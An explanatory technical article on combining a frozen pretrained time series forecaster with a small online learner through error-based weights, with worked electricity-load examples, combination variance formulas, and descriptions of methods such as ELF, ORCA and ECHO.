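# Combining a Frozen Pretrained Forecaster with an Online Learner through Adaptive Weights

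## The two forecasters and the data stream

A time series is a sequence of measurements taken at regular intervals, such as hourly electricity use or daily sales. Forecasting a time series means predicting its next few values. In recent years, companies and universities have released large models, pretrained on many unrelated series, that can forecast series outside their training data. These models are usually not updated once they are in use, even though each new measurement shows how far off an earlier forecast was.

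One way to use that feedback takes little compute and leaves the large model, the frozen forecaster, unchanged. A much smaller model, the online learner, keeps learning from the incoming data. A weighted average combines the two forecasts, with weights that depend on each model's past errors.

### One day of electricity load

European grid operators publish an hourly forecast of the next day's load, the total power that consumers will draw. In *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes*, Kim, Byun and colleagues (2026) used the published forecasts for Germany and six other zones as their frozen forecaster, because nobody outside the operators can retrain the underlying models. A foundation model could replace these forecasts without changing the daily routine.

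A forecast's origin is the time it is issued, and its horizon is the number of steps it covers. Here the origin is midnight UTC and the horizon is 24 hours. At midnight at the start of Tuesday, for example, the online learner takes the operator's forecast and the loads recorded over the previous 168 hours (one week) as input. Each forecaster produces 24 numbers for Tuesday, and the system stores both sets and issues their weighted average.

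A provisional figure for each hour's actual value appears within an hour of that hour's end, though the settled figure can take up to three months more. By about an hour after the next midnight, Tuesday's forecast horizon has passed and its provisional outcome is known.

The frozen forecaster's parameters, the internal numbers fixed by its training, do not change when Tuesday's loads arrive. A foundation model called on Wednesday still receives those loads as part of its input, but it does not receive its own Tuesday forecast or any record of that forecast's error. The online learner can update its parameters using Tuesday's input paired with the 24 true loads as a new training example. The weights can also change once the system has compared the two stored Tuesday forecasts with the true loads.

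The loss has to be computed from the stored forecasts, because an online learner that trained on Tuesday's loads and then forecast Tuesday again would look far better than it was. Kim and colleagues therefore release the outcome of origin *o* only when *o* + *H* ≤ *t*, where *H* is the horizon and *t* is the present. The learner's later use of that outcome does not change the recorded loss.

Most benchmark tests use a denser schedule. In *Lightweight Online Adaption for Time Series Foundation Model Forecasts*, Lee, Toner and colleagues (2025) advance the forecast origin one step at a time. Each model receives the last 520 values and predicts the next 30, 96 or 336, and they update their online learner every 200 steps. Successive forecasts therefore overlap. With a horizon of 96, each of the 96 most recent forecasts covers at least one value that has not yet been observed.

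All of this depends on the true values arriving without anyone having to label them, which is unusual in machine learning. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Context of Errors*, contrast forecasting with text generation, where an exact right answer is rarely available while the model is in use.

### The weighted average

For each hour of the horizon, the combined forecast is

combined = *w* × frozen + (1 − *w*) × online, with *w* between 0 and 1.

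The combined forecast equals the frozen forecast when *w* = 1 and the online learner's forecast when *w* = 0. Because the two weights are non-negative and sum to one, this is a convex combination, so the result always lies between the two forecasts. Its error therefore cannot exceed that of the worse forecast, but if both forecasts for 18:00 are too high, every weighted average of them is too high as well.

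The online learner can be a forecaster in its own right, as it is for Lee and colleagues, or it can be a corrector: a model that predicts the frozen forecaster's error and adds the prediction to its forecast. Kim and colleagues use the second kind. Write *c* for the predicted error, so that the online forecast is frozen + *c*. The formula then collapses to

combined = frozen + (1 − *w*) × *c*,

and the weight becomes a volume knob on the correction. The corrector can be tiny. Kim and colleagues update 37,252 parameters in theirs, while a foundation model may have a hundred million or more.

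### Measuring the error

Two measures recur in this literature. Mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared forecast errors. Mean absolute scaled error (MASE) is the average size of the forecast errors divided by the average size of the errors from a simple rule that repeats the past, such as "same load as at this hour yesterday". The example below uses invented numbers for four hours, in gigawatts, and assumes that the repeat-yesterday rule was off by 3 GW on average in earlier data.

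| Hour | True load | Frozen | Online | Combined, *w* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 52 | 49 | 51.25 |
| 2 | 52 | 53 | 52 | 52.75 |
| 3 | 55 | 57 | 52 | 55.75 |
| 4 | 53 | 54 | 51 | 53.25 |
| Mean absolute error | | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| MSE | | 2.5 | 3.5 | 0.69 |
| MASE | | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The frozen forecast misses by 2, 1, 2 and 1, so its MSE is (4 + 1 + 4 + 1) / 4 = 2.5. The online forecast misses by 1, 0, 3 and 2. Both are off by 1.5 GW on average, so both have a MASE of 1.5 / 3 = 0.5, yet the online learner's MSE is worse because squaring punishes its one miss of 3. (The combined column looks so good because the invented forecasts err on opposite sides of the truth. Real pairs are seldom so obliging.)

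On real data, squared error can fall while absolute error rises. On a standard weather benchmark, with a neural network called PatchTST as the frozen forecaster, Kim and colleagues' combination cut the squared error by 1.26% and raised the absolute error by 1.81%. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the harm from an error grows faster than its size.

A MASE above 1 should mean that the forecast is worse than repeating past values, but the error of that naive forecast is measured on earlier data, and papers differ in which data they use. Kim and colleagues use the whole training period, while Lee and colleagues use the input window just before each forecast, so MASE values from the two papers are not comparable. On ETTh2, a benchmark of hourly readings from an electricity transformer, the five foundation models that Lee and colleagues tested all score between 6.7 and 7.0 at a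 horizon of 336 hours. These scores may be high partly because the forecasts are bad and partly because the naive error was measured on a calmer stretch of the series.

MSE has no built-in reference value for a good forecast, and its size depends on the units. To get around this, Kim and colleagues standardize each series (subtract the training mean, divide by the training standard deviation) and report percentage changes in MSE relative to the frozen forecaster. These percentages show how much the forecast improved, but not whether it was any good to begin with.

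### Foundation models and "zero-shot"

Classical forecasting methods such as ARIMA and exponential smoothing fit one set of parameters to each series, and the neural networks that followed fit one set to each dataset. *$t_0$* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026) describes the old routine of fitting a new model for every dataset, refitting it whenever the data shifted, and tuning it by hand each time.

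Developers train a time series foundation model once, on a large mixed collection of real and often synthetic series, and users then apply it to whatever series they have. *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2025) defines zero-shot forecasting as forecasting a previously unseen dataset with no additional training, adaptation or fine-tuning. The model uses the history of the new series only as input.

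Five pretrained forecasters appear often in work from 2025 and 2026. Amazon's Chronos-2 has 120 million parameters. According to the extended *Chronos-2* report (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026), it accepts up to 8,192 past steps and predicts up to 1,024 future steps in a single pass. *Time Series Foundation Models for Process Model Forecasting* (2025) lists Google's TimesFM 2.5 at 200 million parameters and Salesforce's Moirai 2.0 at 11.4 million. TiRex has 35 million parameters and uses a recurrent network, while most comparable models are transformers, as *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains. Sundial's developers pretrained it on TimeBench, a corpus that *FlexCast* (2026) describes as trillion-scale.

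This list is already becoming dated. In August 2026, Jain and Sen (2026) announced Google's 330-million-parameter successor in *TimesFM-3* and ranked it first among pretrained models on three public benchmarks. Podest, Pichler and colleagues (2026) had replaced TiRex in July with the model described in *TiRex-2*. In November, *When Time Series Foundation Models Fail Under Cross-Channel Dependence* (2026) tested frozen versions of Chronos-2, TimesFM-3, TiRex-2, *t*₀ and a compact model named CITRAS-FM. The combination experiments used older models. Lee and colleagues used small early versions of Chronos and Moirai, and Kim and colleagues used TimesFM 2.5 and Chronos-Bolt, a predecessor of Chronos-2. A small online learner presumably has less to correct when the frozen forecaster is better.

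"Zero-shot" results also deserve some suspicion, because the model may have seen benchmark data during pretraining. Lee and colleagues dropped TimesFM from two of their nine datasets, road traffic and household electricity, because it had been pretrained on both. Podest and colleagues point out that Chronos-2's pretraining data include the training portions of GIFT-Eval, a benchmark used to rank these models. An online learner can still help, but this overlap may make the frozen forecaster look stronger on a public benchmark than it would on a company's private data.

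Even the leading models are not best on every task. The 2026 Chronos-2 paper measured how far each model fell short, on average, of the best model for each task in a benchmark of 100. Chronos-2 had the smallest gap, 4.5%, and the runner-up's was 10.5%. So a user who picks the strongest model on average still loses some accuracy on particular series, and cannot tell in advance which ones.

### Why the forecaster stays frozen

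The usual objection to retraining the large pretrained model on incoming data is the amount of computation it takes, even if the data hold useful feedback. Lee and colleagues compared their online learner with continual fine-tuning of TTM, a relatively small foundation model. Their learner was 2,506 times faster and added 0.38 seconds per update on two ordinary processors. An update has to finish before the next batch of data arrives, often on a machine without a graphics card, so for many users a speed difference this large is reason enough to choose the online learner.

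Retraining can also make a model worse, because a neural network trained further on fresh data tends to lose what it learned from older data, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. For example, a load model updated throughout a mild winter might no longer predict load well during a hard frost. Lee and colleagues note that the known remedies require retraining on large stores of old data, which again takes a lot of computation.

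Kim and colleagues also point out that in regulated or safety-critical systems, any change to the forecasting model triggers an expensive new round of validation. An add-on that works on the model's output can be attached and removed without changing the model.

The last reason, access, currently applies better to the grid operators' forecasts than to the best-known foundation models. Users of a model behind an interface receive its forecasts but not its parameters, so they cannot retrain it. Google serves TimesFM 2.5 this way, through a command in its BigQuery database. But the parameters of Chronos-2 and TimesFM-3 are free to download, and Dai and colleagues, who base their case on closed commercial services, write of what future models "may" become.

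### Three levels of access

Dai and colleagues sort the ways of adapting a forecaster by how much of it the user must be able to reach.

White-box methods change the model's parameters, so they need the whole model on the user's machine. Grey-box methods leave the parameters alone and adjust the model's inputs or intermediate values. To find which adjustment would have reduced the error, they need gradients, which are the rates at which the error changes as each adjustable number changes, traced backwards through the model. TAFAS, a grey-box method from 2025, keeps the forecaster's parameters frozen but still needs these gradients, so it would not run against a service that returns only forecasts. Black-box methods need only the model's input and output.

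The weighted average is a black-box method, so it works the same way whether the frozen forecast comes from a transformer, a grid operator or a spreadsheet. *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (Xie, Odonnat and colleagues, 2026) instead classifies methods by where they intervene in the pipeline. The weighted average spans two of its five categories, combining several models and processing a model's output. Methods that only correct forecasts, such as *COSA*, which adjusts a frozen model's predictions using statistics of recently observed values, belong to the second.

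None of the method's components is new. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) traces the averaging of forecasts back to Francis Galton, who found in 1906 that the mean of 787 guesses at the weight of an ox was very close to the real figure. In 1969 Bates and Granger turned the idea into a statistical method, using the past errors of two forecasts to find the weights that minimize the variance of the combined error. Machine learning researchers took a different approach to the same problem in the 1990s, called prediction with expert advice. Each forecaster is an "expert" whose weight shrinks as its losses mount. The aim is a total loss not much above that of the best expert in hindsight, without assuming anything about how the data arise. In 2013, well before foundation models existed, Devaine and colleagues brought the two lines of work together by applying expert-advice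 rules to one-day-ahead forecasts of electricity load. Kim and colleagues name that study as the closest precedent for their own.

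## Why a weighted average can beat both forecasters

Bates and Granger's example used two forecasts of airline passenger miles for each month of 1953, one from exponential smoothing and one from a Box-Jenkins model. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (Liu and Vasnev, 2026) reprints the monthly errors. Exponential smoothing had an MSE of 196 and the Box-Jenkins model had an MSE of 188. A plain average of the two forecasts had an MSE of 150, which is 20% below the Box-Jenkins model's.

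In July the two errors were −24 and +10, so the average missed by only 7. In June they were −17 and −22, and averaging did not help. The errors had opposite signs in only five of the twelve months, but because the two methods were about equally good, that was enough for the average to beat both.

### The variance of the average

Let forecaster 1 be the frozen forecaster and forecaster 2 the online learner, with errors *e*₁ and *e*₂. Because the weights sum to one, the error of the average is the same average of the errors:

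*e* = *w* × *e*₁ + (1 − *w*) × *e*₂.

Suppose for now that neither forecaster is too high or too low on average. Write *s*₁ and *s*₂ for the standard deviations of the two errors and *r* for their correlation, which is 1 if the errors always move together and 0 if they are unrelated. Squaring the line above and averaging over many forecasts gives the variance of the combined error:

*V* = *w*²*s*₁² + (1 − *w*)²*s*₂² + 2*w*(1 − *w*) *r* *s*₁*s*₂.

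The first two terms are small because squaring a fraction shrinks it. At *w* = 0.5, each forecaster contributes only a quarter of its own variance. The third term adds some variance back, by an amount that depends on *r*. For two equally good forecasters and equal weights, *V* is (1 + *r*)/2 times the variance of either one, so averaging halves the variance when the errors are uncorrelated (*r* = 0) and doesn't change it when they are identical (*r* = 1).

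Plotted against *w*, the variance is a U-shaped curve that passes through *s*₂² at *w* = 0 and *s*₁² at *w* = 1. Setting its slope to zero gives the best weight on forecaster 1,

*w*\* = (*s*₂² − *r* *s*₁*s*₂) / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² − 2*r* *s*₁*s*₂),

and putting that weight back into the formula gives the lowest variance,

*V*\* = *s*₁²*s*₂²(1 − *r*²) / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² − 2*r* *s*₁*s*₂).

Both single forecasts are points on the same curve, so its lowest point cannot be above either of them. In *The forecast combination puzzle*, Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues prove this for any number of forecasts, provided the weights are fixed. In practice, the weights have to be estimated from past errors, and this estimation adds error.

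If the frozen forecaster has *s*₁ = 1, the online learner has *s*₂ = 1.2, and *r* = 0.5, the best weight on the frozen forecaster is (1.44 − 0.6) / (1 + 1.44 − 1.2) = 0.84 / 1.24, or about 0.68. The combined forecast then has an error variance of 1.08 / 1.24, or about 0.87. Although the online learner's MSE is 44% higher than the frozen forecaster's, averaging the two gives an MSE 13% lower than the frozen forecaster's alone. Equal weights would give 0.91, which is not much worse.

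The gain fades quickly as the correlation rises. Here are the same two forecasters at other values of *r*, with *w* confined to the range from 0 to 1 in the last two columns:

| Correlation *r* | *w*\* from the formula | Lowest variance | Gain over the frozen forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 70% |
| 0 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 41% |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 13% |
| 0.7 | 0.79 | 0.97 | 3% |
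| 0.8 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.3% |
| 0.9 | 1.29 | 1.00 | none |

In the last row the formula asks for a weight of 1.29 on the frozen forecaster and −0.29 on the online learner. This is less strange than it looks. At such a high correlation the online learner's error is mostly an enlarged copy of the frozen forecaster's, so the truth probably lies on the far side of the frozen forecast, and the negative weight moves the forecast that way. But a convex combination cannot have negative weights. The best it can do is keep the frozen forecast alone and gain nothing. (Even with the negative weight the variance would only fall to 0.98.)

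If the better forecaster has all the weight, moving a small share *a* to the other one changes the variance by roughly −2*a* *s*₁(*s*₁ − *r* *s*₂). This is a reduction only if *r* < *s*₁/*s*₂, so for averaging to help, **the correlation must be below the smaller standard deviation divided by the larger**. In the example the limit is 1/1.2, or 0.83. It is 0.5 for an online learner whose typical error is twice the frozen forecaster's, while for two equally accurate forecasters any correlation below 1 is low enough. The same limit applies when physicists combine two measurements of the same quantity. *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method* (2016) gives the less precise measurement a weight of exactly zero at the limit and a negative weight beyond it.

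All of this also holds for biased forecasts if MSE is the measure. The two MSEs then replace *s*₁² and *s*₂², and the average product of the two errors replaces *r* *s*₁*s*₂. For the 1953 airline forecasts, that average product is 108, so *r* is about 0.56 and the best weight on the smoothing method is 0.47, which means equal weights were already close to the best possible.

### The disagreement identity

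The variance formula describes an average over many forecasts. For squared error there is also an exact identity that holds for every single forecast:

loss of the average = weighted average of the two losses − weighted disagreement.

The weighted disagreement is the weighted average of the squared differences between each forecast and the combined one. For two forecasts, it equals *w*(1 − *w*) times the squared difference between them. Krogh and Vedelsby published the result in 1994, and *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) proves it in a few lines. Each forecaster's error equals the combined error plus the difference between that forecast and the combined one. Squaring these errors and taking their weighted average gives the combined squared error plus the weighted disagreement, because the weighted differences sum to zero and the cross terms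 vanish.

In the third hour of the invented load example, the true load was 55 GW, the frozen forecast was 57 and the online forecast was 52, with a weight of *w* = 0.75 on the frozen forecast. The squared errors are 4 and 9, and their weighted average is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 9 = 5.25. The disagreement is 0.75 × 0.25 × 5² = 4.69. Subtracting it from the weighted average leaves 0.56, which is the squared error of the combined forecast of 55.75.

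If the true load had been 60 instead, the same two forecasts would have squared errors of 9 and 64, with a weighted average of 22.75. Subtracting the same disagreement of 4.69 leaves 18.06, about twice the loss of the frozen forecast alone. The disagreement depends only on the forecasts and the weights, so a user can compute it before the true load arrives. But the combination beats the better forecaster only if the disagreement is larger than the amount the worse forecaster adds to the average loss.

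The limit on *r* is equivalent to a condition that is easier to check. Adding a little of the worse forecaster helps only if the mean squared gap between the two forecasts is larger than the difference between their MSEs. In the example with *r* = 0.5, the gap is 1.24 and the difference is 0.44, so the condition holds. With *r* = 0.9, the gap shrinks to 0.28 and the condition fails.

For a corrector, the gap between the two forecasts is the predicted error *c*, so the condition is simply that the corrections point the right way on average, with large corrections counting for more. If they do, applying some fraction of the correction lowers the MSE, even when applying all of it would raise it. For example, if we treat the online learner with *s*₂ = 1.2 as a corrector, applying its full correction makes the frozen forecast 44% worse, while applying about a third of it makes the forecast 13%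 better.

The identity is specific to squared error and the ordinary weighted mean. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) notes that it fails for squared error under any other combining rule. It also fails for absolute error. If both forecasts are on the same side of the truth, the absolute error of their weighted average is exactly the weighted average of their absolute errors, with nothing subtracted.

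### Cancelling errors and following the better forecaster

With a fixed weight, the airline average gained accuracy mostly because the two forecasters' errors partly cancelled in some months. A weight that changes over time can also improve the average by moving towards whichever forecaster is currently better, even if their errors never cancel.

Suppose both forecasters are always too high, so their errors never cancel. The frozen one is off by 1 GW all winter and 2 GW all summer, and the online one is off by 2 GW in winter and 1 GW in summer. Each has an MSE of 2.5 over the year. A fixed equal average is off by 1.5 GW all year, for an MSE of 2.25. It is less accurate than the better forecaster in each season, but it beats both over the year because squaring gives so much weight to the 2 GW errors. A weight that moves entirely to the better forecaster each season lowers the MSE to 1.

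A weight that follows the better forecaster can also make the combination worse than both forecasters, which a fixed weight cannot do. If the weight always changes one season late, the combination uses the worse forecaster all year and has an MSE of 4, well above that of either forecaster alone. Kim and colleagues saw a milder version on the ETTh2 transformer data, where a combination of four experts did worse than every one of them. At any single origin, the average can be no worse than the worst forecast in it, but when the weights move, its total error can still exceed that of every forecaster.

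Both effects appear in real data. Lee and colleagues plot the errors of the foundation model Moirai, their online learner and the weighted average over a stretch of ETTh1, another dataset of transformer readings. Moirai leads in some intervals and the online learner in others, but the average's error is generally lower than both. Shifting weight toward the better forecaster could at best match that forecaster at each moment, so some of the gain must come from the two forecasters' errors cancelling. They also plot the weight on Chronos, another foundation model, over time for each series in ETTh1. For most series the weight drifts down as the online learner sees more data, but for a few Chronos stays ahead throughout.

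The contribution of each effect varies a lot. Fracarolli and Riezler (2026), in *Which Model, For Which Variable?*, forecast 94 clinical variables, such as heart rate and lactate, for intensive-care patients in five hospital databases. They had 14 models to choose from and used weights that differed between variables but did not change over time. Compared with using the best single model everywhere, picking the best model for each variable lowered the MSE by 3.8% on average, and blending several models for each variable lowered it by 8.7%. So more than half of the gain came from mixing forecasts, and the rest could be had by picking the best model for each variable.

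At the other extreme, on the load forecasts for Hungary, Kim and colleagues' two-expert combination put all its weight on the online corrector. It cut the MSE by 57%, the same as the corrector alone, so averaging contributed nothing. On their 14 pairings of a benchmark dataset with a neural network trained for it, the combination had a lower MSE than both of its experts in seven cases. The largest margin was about half a percentage point, and every margin was smaller than the spread between repeated runs. Such small margins are not very surprising, because a corrector inherits most of the frozen forecaster's error, so the two experts' errors tend to be highly correlated.

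### Why the two forecasters might err differently

Ideally the two forecasts would fall on opposite sides of the truth, but Wang and colleagues point out that this rarely happens, because forecasters usually learn from overlapping information and use similar methods. Large pretrained models, for example, all extrapolate from the same numerical history. *Nexus* (2026), which describes a forecasting system that also reads text about events, reports correlations of 0.86 to 0.94 between the errors of different foundation models. At a correlation of 0.9, averaging two equally accurate models reduces the MSE by only 5%.

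Adding more models of the same kind would not change this much. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) considers a case with 28 equally skilled models of infectious disease. Averaging all 28 cuts the expected error by about half if their errors are moderately correlated, but by 20% to 30% if the errors are strongly correlated. Among the study's real disease models, one cluster of 14 had an average correlation of 0.86.

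New information does more to reduce the correlation between forecasters' errors. On weather and electricity data, *Nexus* reports correlations of only 0.31 to 0.51 between the errors of its event-based forecasts and those of the foundation models. On financial markets, where the accompanying text helps little in predicting price movements, the correlations between all the forecasters' errors were 0.78 to 0.88.

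The online learner uses the same measurements as the frozen forecaster, so any difference between them has to come from what each has learned. The frozen forecaster has learned patterns common to many series, but it uses only a limited window of the current one. It can miss a pattern specific to one electrical transformer or grid, especially one that shows up only over a longer stretch. The online learner has trained on all the data so far and can pick up that pattern. But it has only one series to learn from and uses a much simpler model, so it will fit some noise. There is no strong reason for these two kinds of error to coincide.

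The hospital study supports this. Fracarolli and Riezler report an average correlation of 0.82 to 0.87 between the errors of any two models in their pool. Among the models with learned parameters, the two zero-shot foundation models had the errors least correlated with the rest. They forecast these variables only moderately well, but still received weight because their errors differed more from the other models' errors. At a correlation of 0.82, the weaker of two forecasters can have a typical error up to 22% larger than the stronger one's and still improve the weighted average. At 0.87, the limit is about 15%.

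A combination can also do better because its models adapt at different rates, which Wang and colleagues list among the main reasons combinations succeed. Some series change abruptly, and a model that suits the old behaviour may be slow to fit the new.

### What no convex combination can do

A convex combination of two forecasts always lies between them. If the forecasts are 57 and 52 GW and the true load is 60 GW, the combined forecast is off by at least 3 GW, whatever rule sets the weights.

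The same limit applies to errors that persist. Suppose that each forecaster's error consists of a part of its own, *u*₁ or *u*₂, and a part *b* that both have in common. Then

*w*(*u*₁ + *b*) + (1 − *w*)(*u*₂ + *b*) = *w* *u*₁ + (1 − *w*)*u*₂ + *b*.

The weights on *b* sum to one, so the combined forecast contains all of *b* for any *w*. Kim and colleagues derive this for load figures that grid operators later revise. Each revision shifts every expert's error by the same amount.

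Adding a common error of 1 to both forecasters in the earlier example, with *r* = 0.5, raises their MSEs from 1 and 1.44 to 2 and 2.44. The best weight is still 0.68, and the MSE of the average rises from 0.87 to 1.87. The saving is still 0.13, but that is now only about 6% of the better forecaster's MSE. If only the frozen forecaster had the bias, the average would keep just the share *w* of it, so an online learner that has learned to remove the bias can eliminate most of it from the average.

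Letting the weights sum to something other than one does not remove the common error *b* either. If they sum to 0.9, then 0.9*b* remains, and *b* disappears only when the weights sum to zero. Changing the sum does help if the common error is one of scale. When true loads run 5% above the figures that both forecasters learned to predict, weights that sum to 1.05 correct the difference, but they no longer form a convex combination.

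Adding a separate term to the average does remove a constant error that both forecasters share. Liu and Vasnev show how much this can matter in the airline data, where the combined error in one month had a correlation of about 0.54 with the error in the month before. Both methods' forecasts were too low in March 1953, by 18 and 24, and again in April, by 18 and 22. The average missed by 20 in April. Adding half of March's combined error, 10.5, would have cut that miss to 9.5. Over the whole year, the same correction lowers the MSE from 150 to 103, a larger improvement than averaging had brought. However, the correction depends on having a recent error. In Liu and Vasnev's tests on a survey of professional economic forecasters, most of the benefit was gone at a horizon of four quarters.

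## How the online learner is built and updated

An online learner has to require little compute to update, and its forecasts have to be accurate enough to receive some weight. It can be a corrector, which predicts a correction *c* to the frozen forecast, or a parallel forecaster, which predicts the series without using the frozen forecast. If *w* is the weight on the frozen forecast, the weighted average with a corrector is frozen + (1 − *w*) × *c*, which applies a fraction of the correction. The same formula holds for a parallel forecaster if *c* is its forecast minus the frozen one, so the designs differ only in how the learner arrives at *c*.

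### ELF, a parallel forecaster

The online learner in ELF, Lee and colleagues' method, is a linear model, so each predicted value is a weighted sum of quantities computed from the input window. Linear models do well on many forecasting benchmarks, and their best weights can be calculated exactly with a single formula, whereas a neural network needs many small training steps.

ELF forecasts each series from its own past 520 values, as follows:

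1. Subtract the window's mean, so that the model works with the shape of the series and not its level.
2. Apply a Fourier transform, which rewrites the window as a sum of waves. One complex number per frequency records that wave's strength and timing.
3. Drop the highest 10% of the frequencies. These are waves that repeat about every two time steps and are often mostly noise.
4. Multiply the remaining numbers by a weight matrix *W*, which gives the waves of the forecast.
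5. Transform these back into a sequence of *H* values and add the mean.

Dropping the high frequencies from both the windows and the outcomes leaves *W* with about 19% fewer entries and reduces accuracy only slightly. On ETTm1, which has electrical transformer readings every 15 minutes, Lee and colleagues found that dropping 20% of the frequencies raised the MASE by only about 0.001.

To find *W*, ELF places the transformed windows it has seen in the rows of a matrix *X* and the transformed outcomes in the rows of a matrix *Y*. Then

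*W* = (*X*′*X* + *λI*)⁻¹ *X*′*Y*,

where *X*′ is the conjugate transpose of *X* (rows and columns swapped, and the sign of each imaginary part reversed) and *I* is the identity matrix. This is ridge regression. It minimizes the squared errors plus *λ* times the sum of the squared weights, with *λ* = 20 in all of the experiments. The penalty keeps the weights small while there are few examples, and it matters less as examples accumulate.

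The result doesn't depend on the order in which the examples arrived, so new data cannot overwrite old data as they can in a neural network. But it also means a window from two years ago counts as much as one from last week. Other least-squares learners gradually discount old examples.

### Updating ELF every 200 steps

The expensive part of the formula is the inverse. Write *A* for *X*′*X* + *λI*, which has about as many rows and columns as the window has values. After 200 time steps there are 200 new windows, which form the rows of a matrix *N*, and *A* becomes *A* + *N*′*N*. ELF does not invert this new matrix from scratch. It uses the Woodbury identity, which gives the new inverse as

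*A*⁻¹ − *A*⁻¹ *N*′ (*I* + *N* *A*⁻¹ *N*′)⁻¹ *N* *A*⁻¹.

ELF already has *A*⁻¹ from the previous update, so it only has to invert the matrix in brackets. This matrix is 200 by 200, with one row and one column for each new window.

The smallest case shows why this works. If the model has one input and a single new example *x* arrives, *A* is just a number *a*, and the identity reads

1/(*a* + *x*²) = 1/*a* − (*x*/*a*)² / (1 + *x*²/*a*).

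With *a* = 4 and *x* = 2, both sides equal 1/8. This saves no computation, because every term is a single number. But with 520 inputs and one new example, *A* is a 520-by-520 matrix, while the bracket is still a single number. Similarly, 200 new windows can change *A* in at most 200 independent directions, so a 200-by-200 matrix is enough to describe the change.

Inverting an *n*-by-*n* matrix takes roughly *n*³ operations, so a 520-by-520 inversion takes about 18 times as many as the smaller one. But in a test on ETTh1 with no frequencies dropped, using the identity made fitting and forecasting together only about 25% faster, presumably because ELF still has to multiply by the large matrix *A*⁻¹ and produce the forecasts. When updates are very infrequent, using the identity is slower than inverting *A* from scratch, because the number of windows in each batch then exceeds the number of values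 in a window.

Most of ELF's speed comes from using a small linear model. An update takes 0.38 seconds, while each round of fine-tuning TTM in Lee and colleagues' comparison took 911.52 seconds, or about 15 minutes. Fifteen minutes would be fast enough for a single hourly dataset with 200 hours between updates. The difference matters more to a cloud operator with thousands of series, or with new data every minute.

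ELF assumes no training data from the series, so its learner starts by repeating the value from one season earlier, such as the same hour the day before. The learner does not affect the combined forecast until after five updates, which take 1,000 time steps, or about six weeks of hourly data.

In one example from a road-traffic dataset, TTM predicted the daily cycle well but missed the weekend drop in traffic, although its 512-hour input window covered three weeks. ELF's linear model had learned the drop from the series and predicted it. On two cloud-computing series, the linear model also predicted regular spikes that TTM had missed.

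### Parallel forecaster or corrector

A parallel forecaster that also takes the frozen forecast as an input is close to a corrector. With plain least squares, the two would be identical, because predicting the series from the window and the frozen forecast gives the same result as predicting the frozen forecast's error from those inputs and adding the predicted error to the frozen forecast.

A ridge penalty pulls the weights towards zero, which makes a corrector behave differently from ELF's model. When all weights are zero, a corrector returns the frozen forecast, while ELF's model returns a flat line at the window's mean. A corrector therefore has the safer default when the frozen forecaster is good and data are scarce. However, it inherits most of the frozen forecaster's errors, so averaging the two forecasts cancels less error.

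Dai and colleagues make a related objection to ELF, that its small model has to forecast the series on its own and so contributes little wherever the frozen forecaster is consistently better.

The experimental evidence is mixed. In *ECHO*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026) built a linear corrector that resembles ELF's model, and it did better than a version that predicted the series from the window alone. But when they gave ELF the frozen forecast as an extra input, its MSE on the hourly transformer data hardly changed (0.296 with the forecast, 0.295 without).

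The same experiments, with TimesFM 2.5 as the frozen forecaster, allow a direct comparison of the corrector with the original ELF:

| MSE | Hourly transformer data | 15-minute transformer data | Exchange rates | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen forecaster | 0.306 | 0.214 | 0.059 | 0.135 |
| ELF | 0.295 | 0.211 | 0.067 | 0.133 |
| Linear corrector | 0.307 | 0.202 | 0.070 | 0.122 |

Each design does better on two of the four. The comparison somewhat favours ELF, because ELF's figures include the weighted average with the frozen forecast, while the corrector always applied its full correction.

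### How the correctors work

Recent correctors take similar inputs. They differ more in where their initial training data come from and how often they are updated afterwards. In the table, a completed forecast is one whose whole horizon has passed.

| Corrector | First trained on | Later updates |
|---|---|---|
| ORCA's adapter (Dai and colleagues) | The first 3,000 completed forecasts | 10 training steps every *H* time steps |
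| ECHO, recent errors (Zhang and colleagues) | Earlier data from the same series | A full refit about every 4,096 time steps |
| ECHO, past analogues (Zhang and colleagues) | 50,000 examples from other series | None |
| Static corrector (Kim and colleagues) | Earlier data from the same series | None |
| Online corrector (Kim and colleagues) | Held-out data from the same series | One training step per 64 completed forecasts (8 for electricity load) |

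ORCA, the method of Dai and colleagues, uses an adapter that takes the input window and the frozen model's forecast. The adapter splits them into a smooth trend and a remainder, passes each part through its own linear layers, and then mixes information across the different series in the dataset. Dai and colleagues kept it linear because forecast errors are noisy and a more flexible model would fit the noise. Because the adapter is trained on squared error, it approximates the frozen model's average error for a given window and forecast.

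ORCA stores the last 3,000 completed forecasts and favours recent ones when it draws training examples. It also discourages abrupt changes. If *a* is the adapter's current weight in the average, each update in effect trains the adapter towards

(observed error + *a* × the previous adapter's prediction) / (1 + *a*).

Suppose the frozen forecast was 2 GW too low and the previous adapter would have added 1 GW. With *a* = 0.5, the new adapter's target is a correction of about 1.7 GW. If the adapter has done so badly that *a* is close to 0, the target is the full 2 GW, because the previous adapter's correction no longer reduces it.

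ORCA needs more computation than ELF. On ETTh1 with Chronos-2, a round of training takes about two seconds on a high-end graphics card, and each correction adds 17 milliseconds to the 121 milliseconds Chronos-2 takes to forecast.

In **ECHO**, Zhang and colleagues combine two correctors, weighting them by past performance. The first is the linear corrector in the comparison above. Like ELF, it uses a Fourier transform and ridge regression, but it predicts the Fourier components of the error from those of the window and the frozen forecast. It also gives less weight to examples it fits very badly, so that a few extreme days do not dominate the fit.

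Updating this corrector during use brought only small gains over leaving it unchanged after the first fit. The update schedule may partly explain this. By default, the corrector saves one forecast in 64 and refits after 64 saved forecasts. On hourly data that takes 4,096 hours, which is longer than the test portion of ETTh1 (about 3,500 hours).

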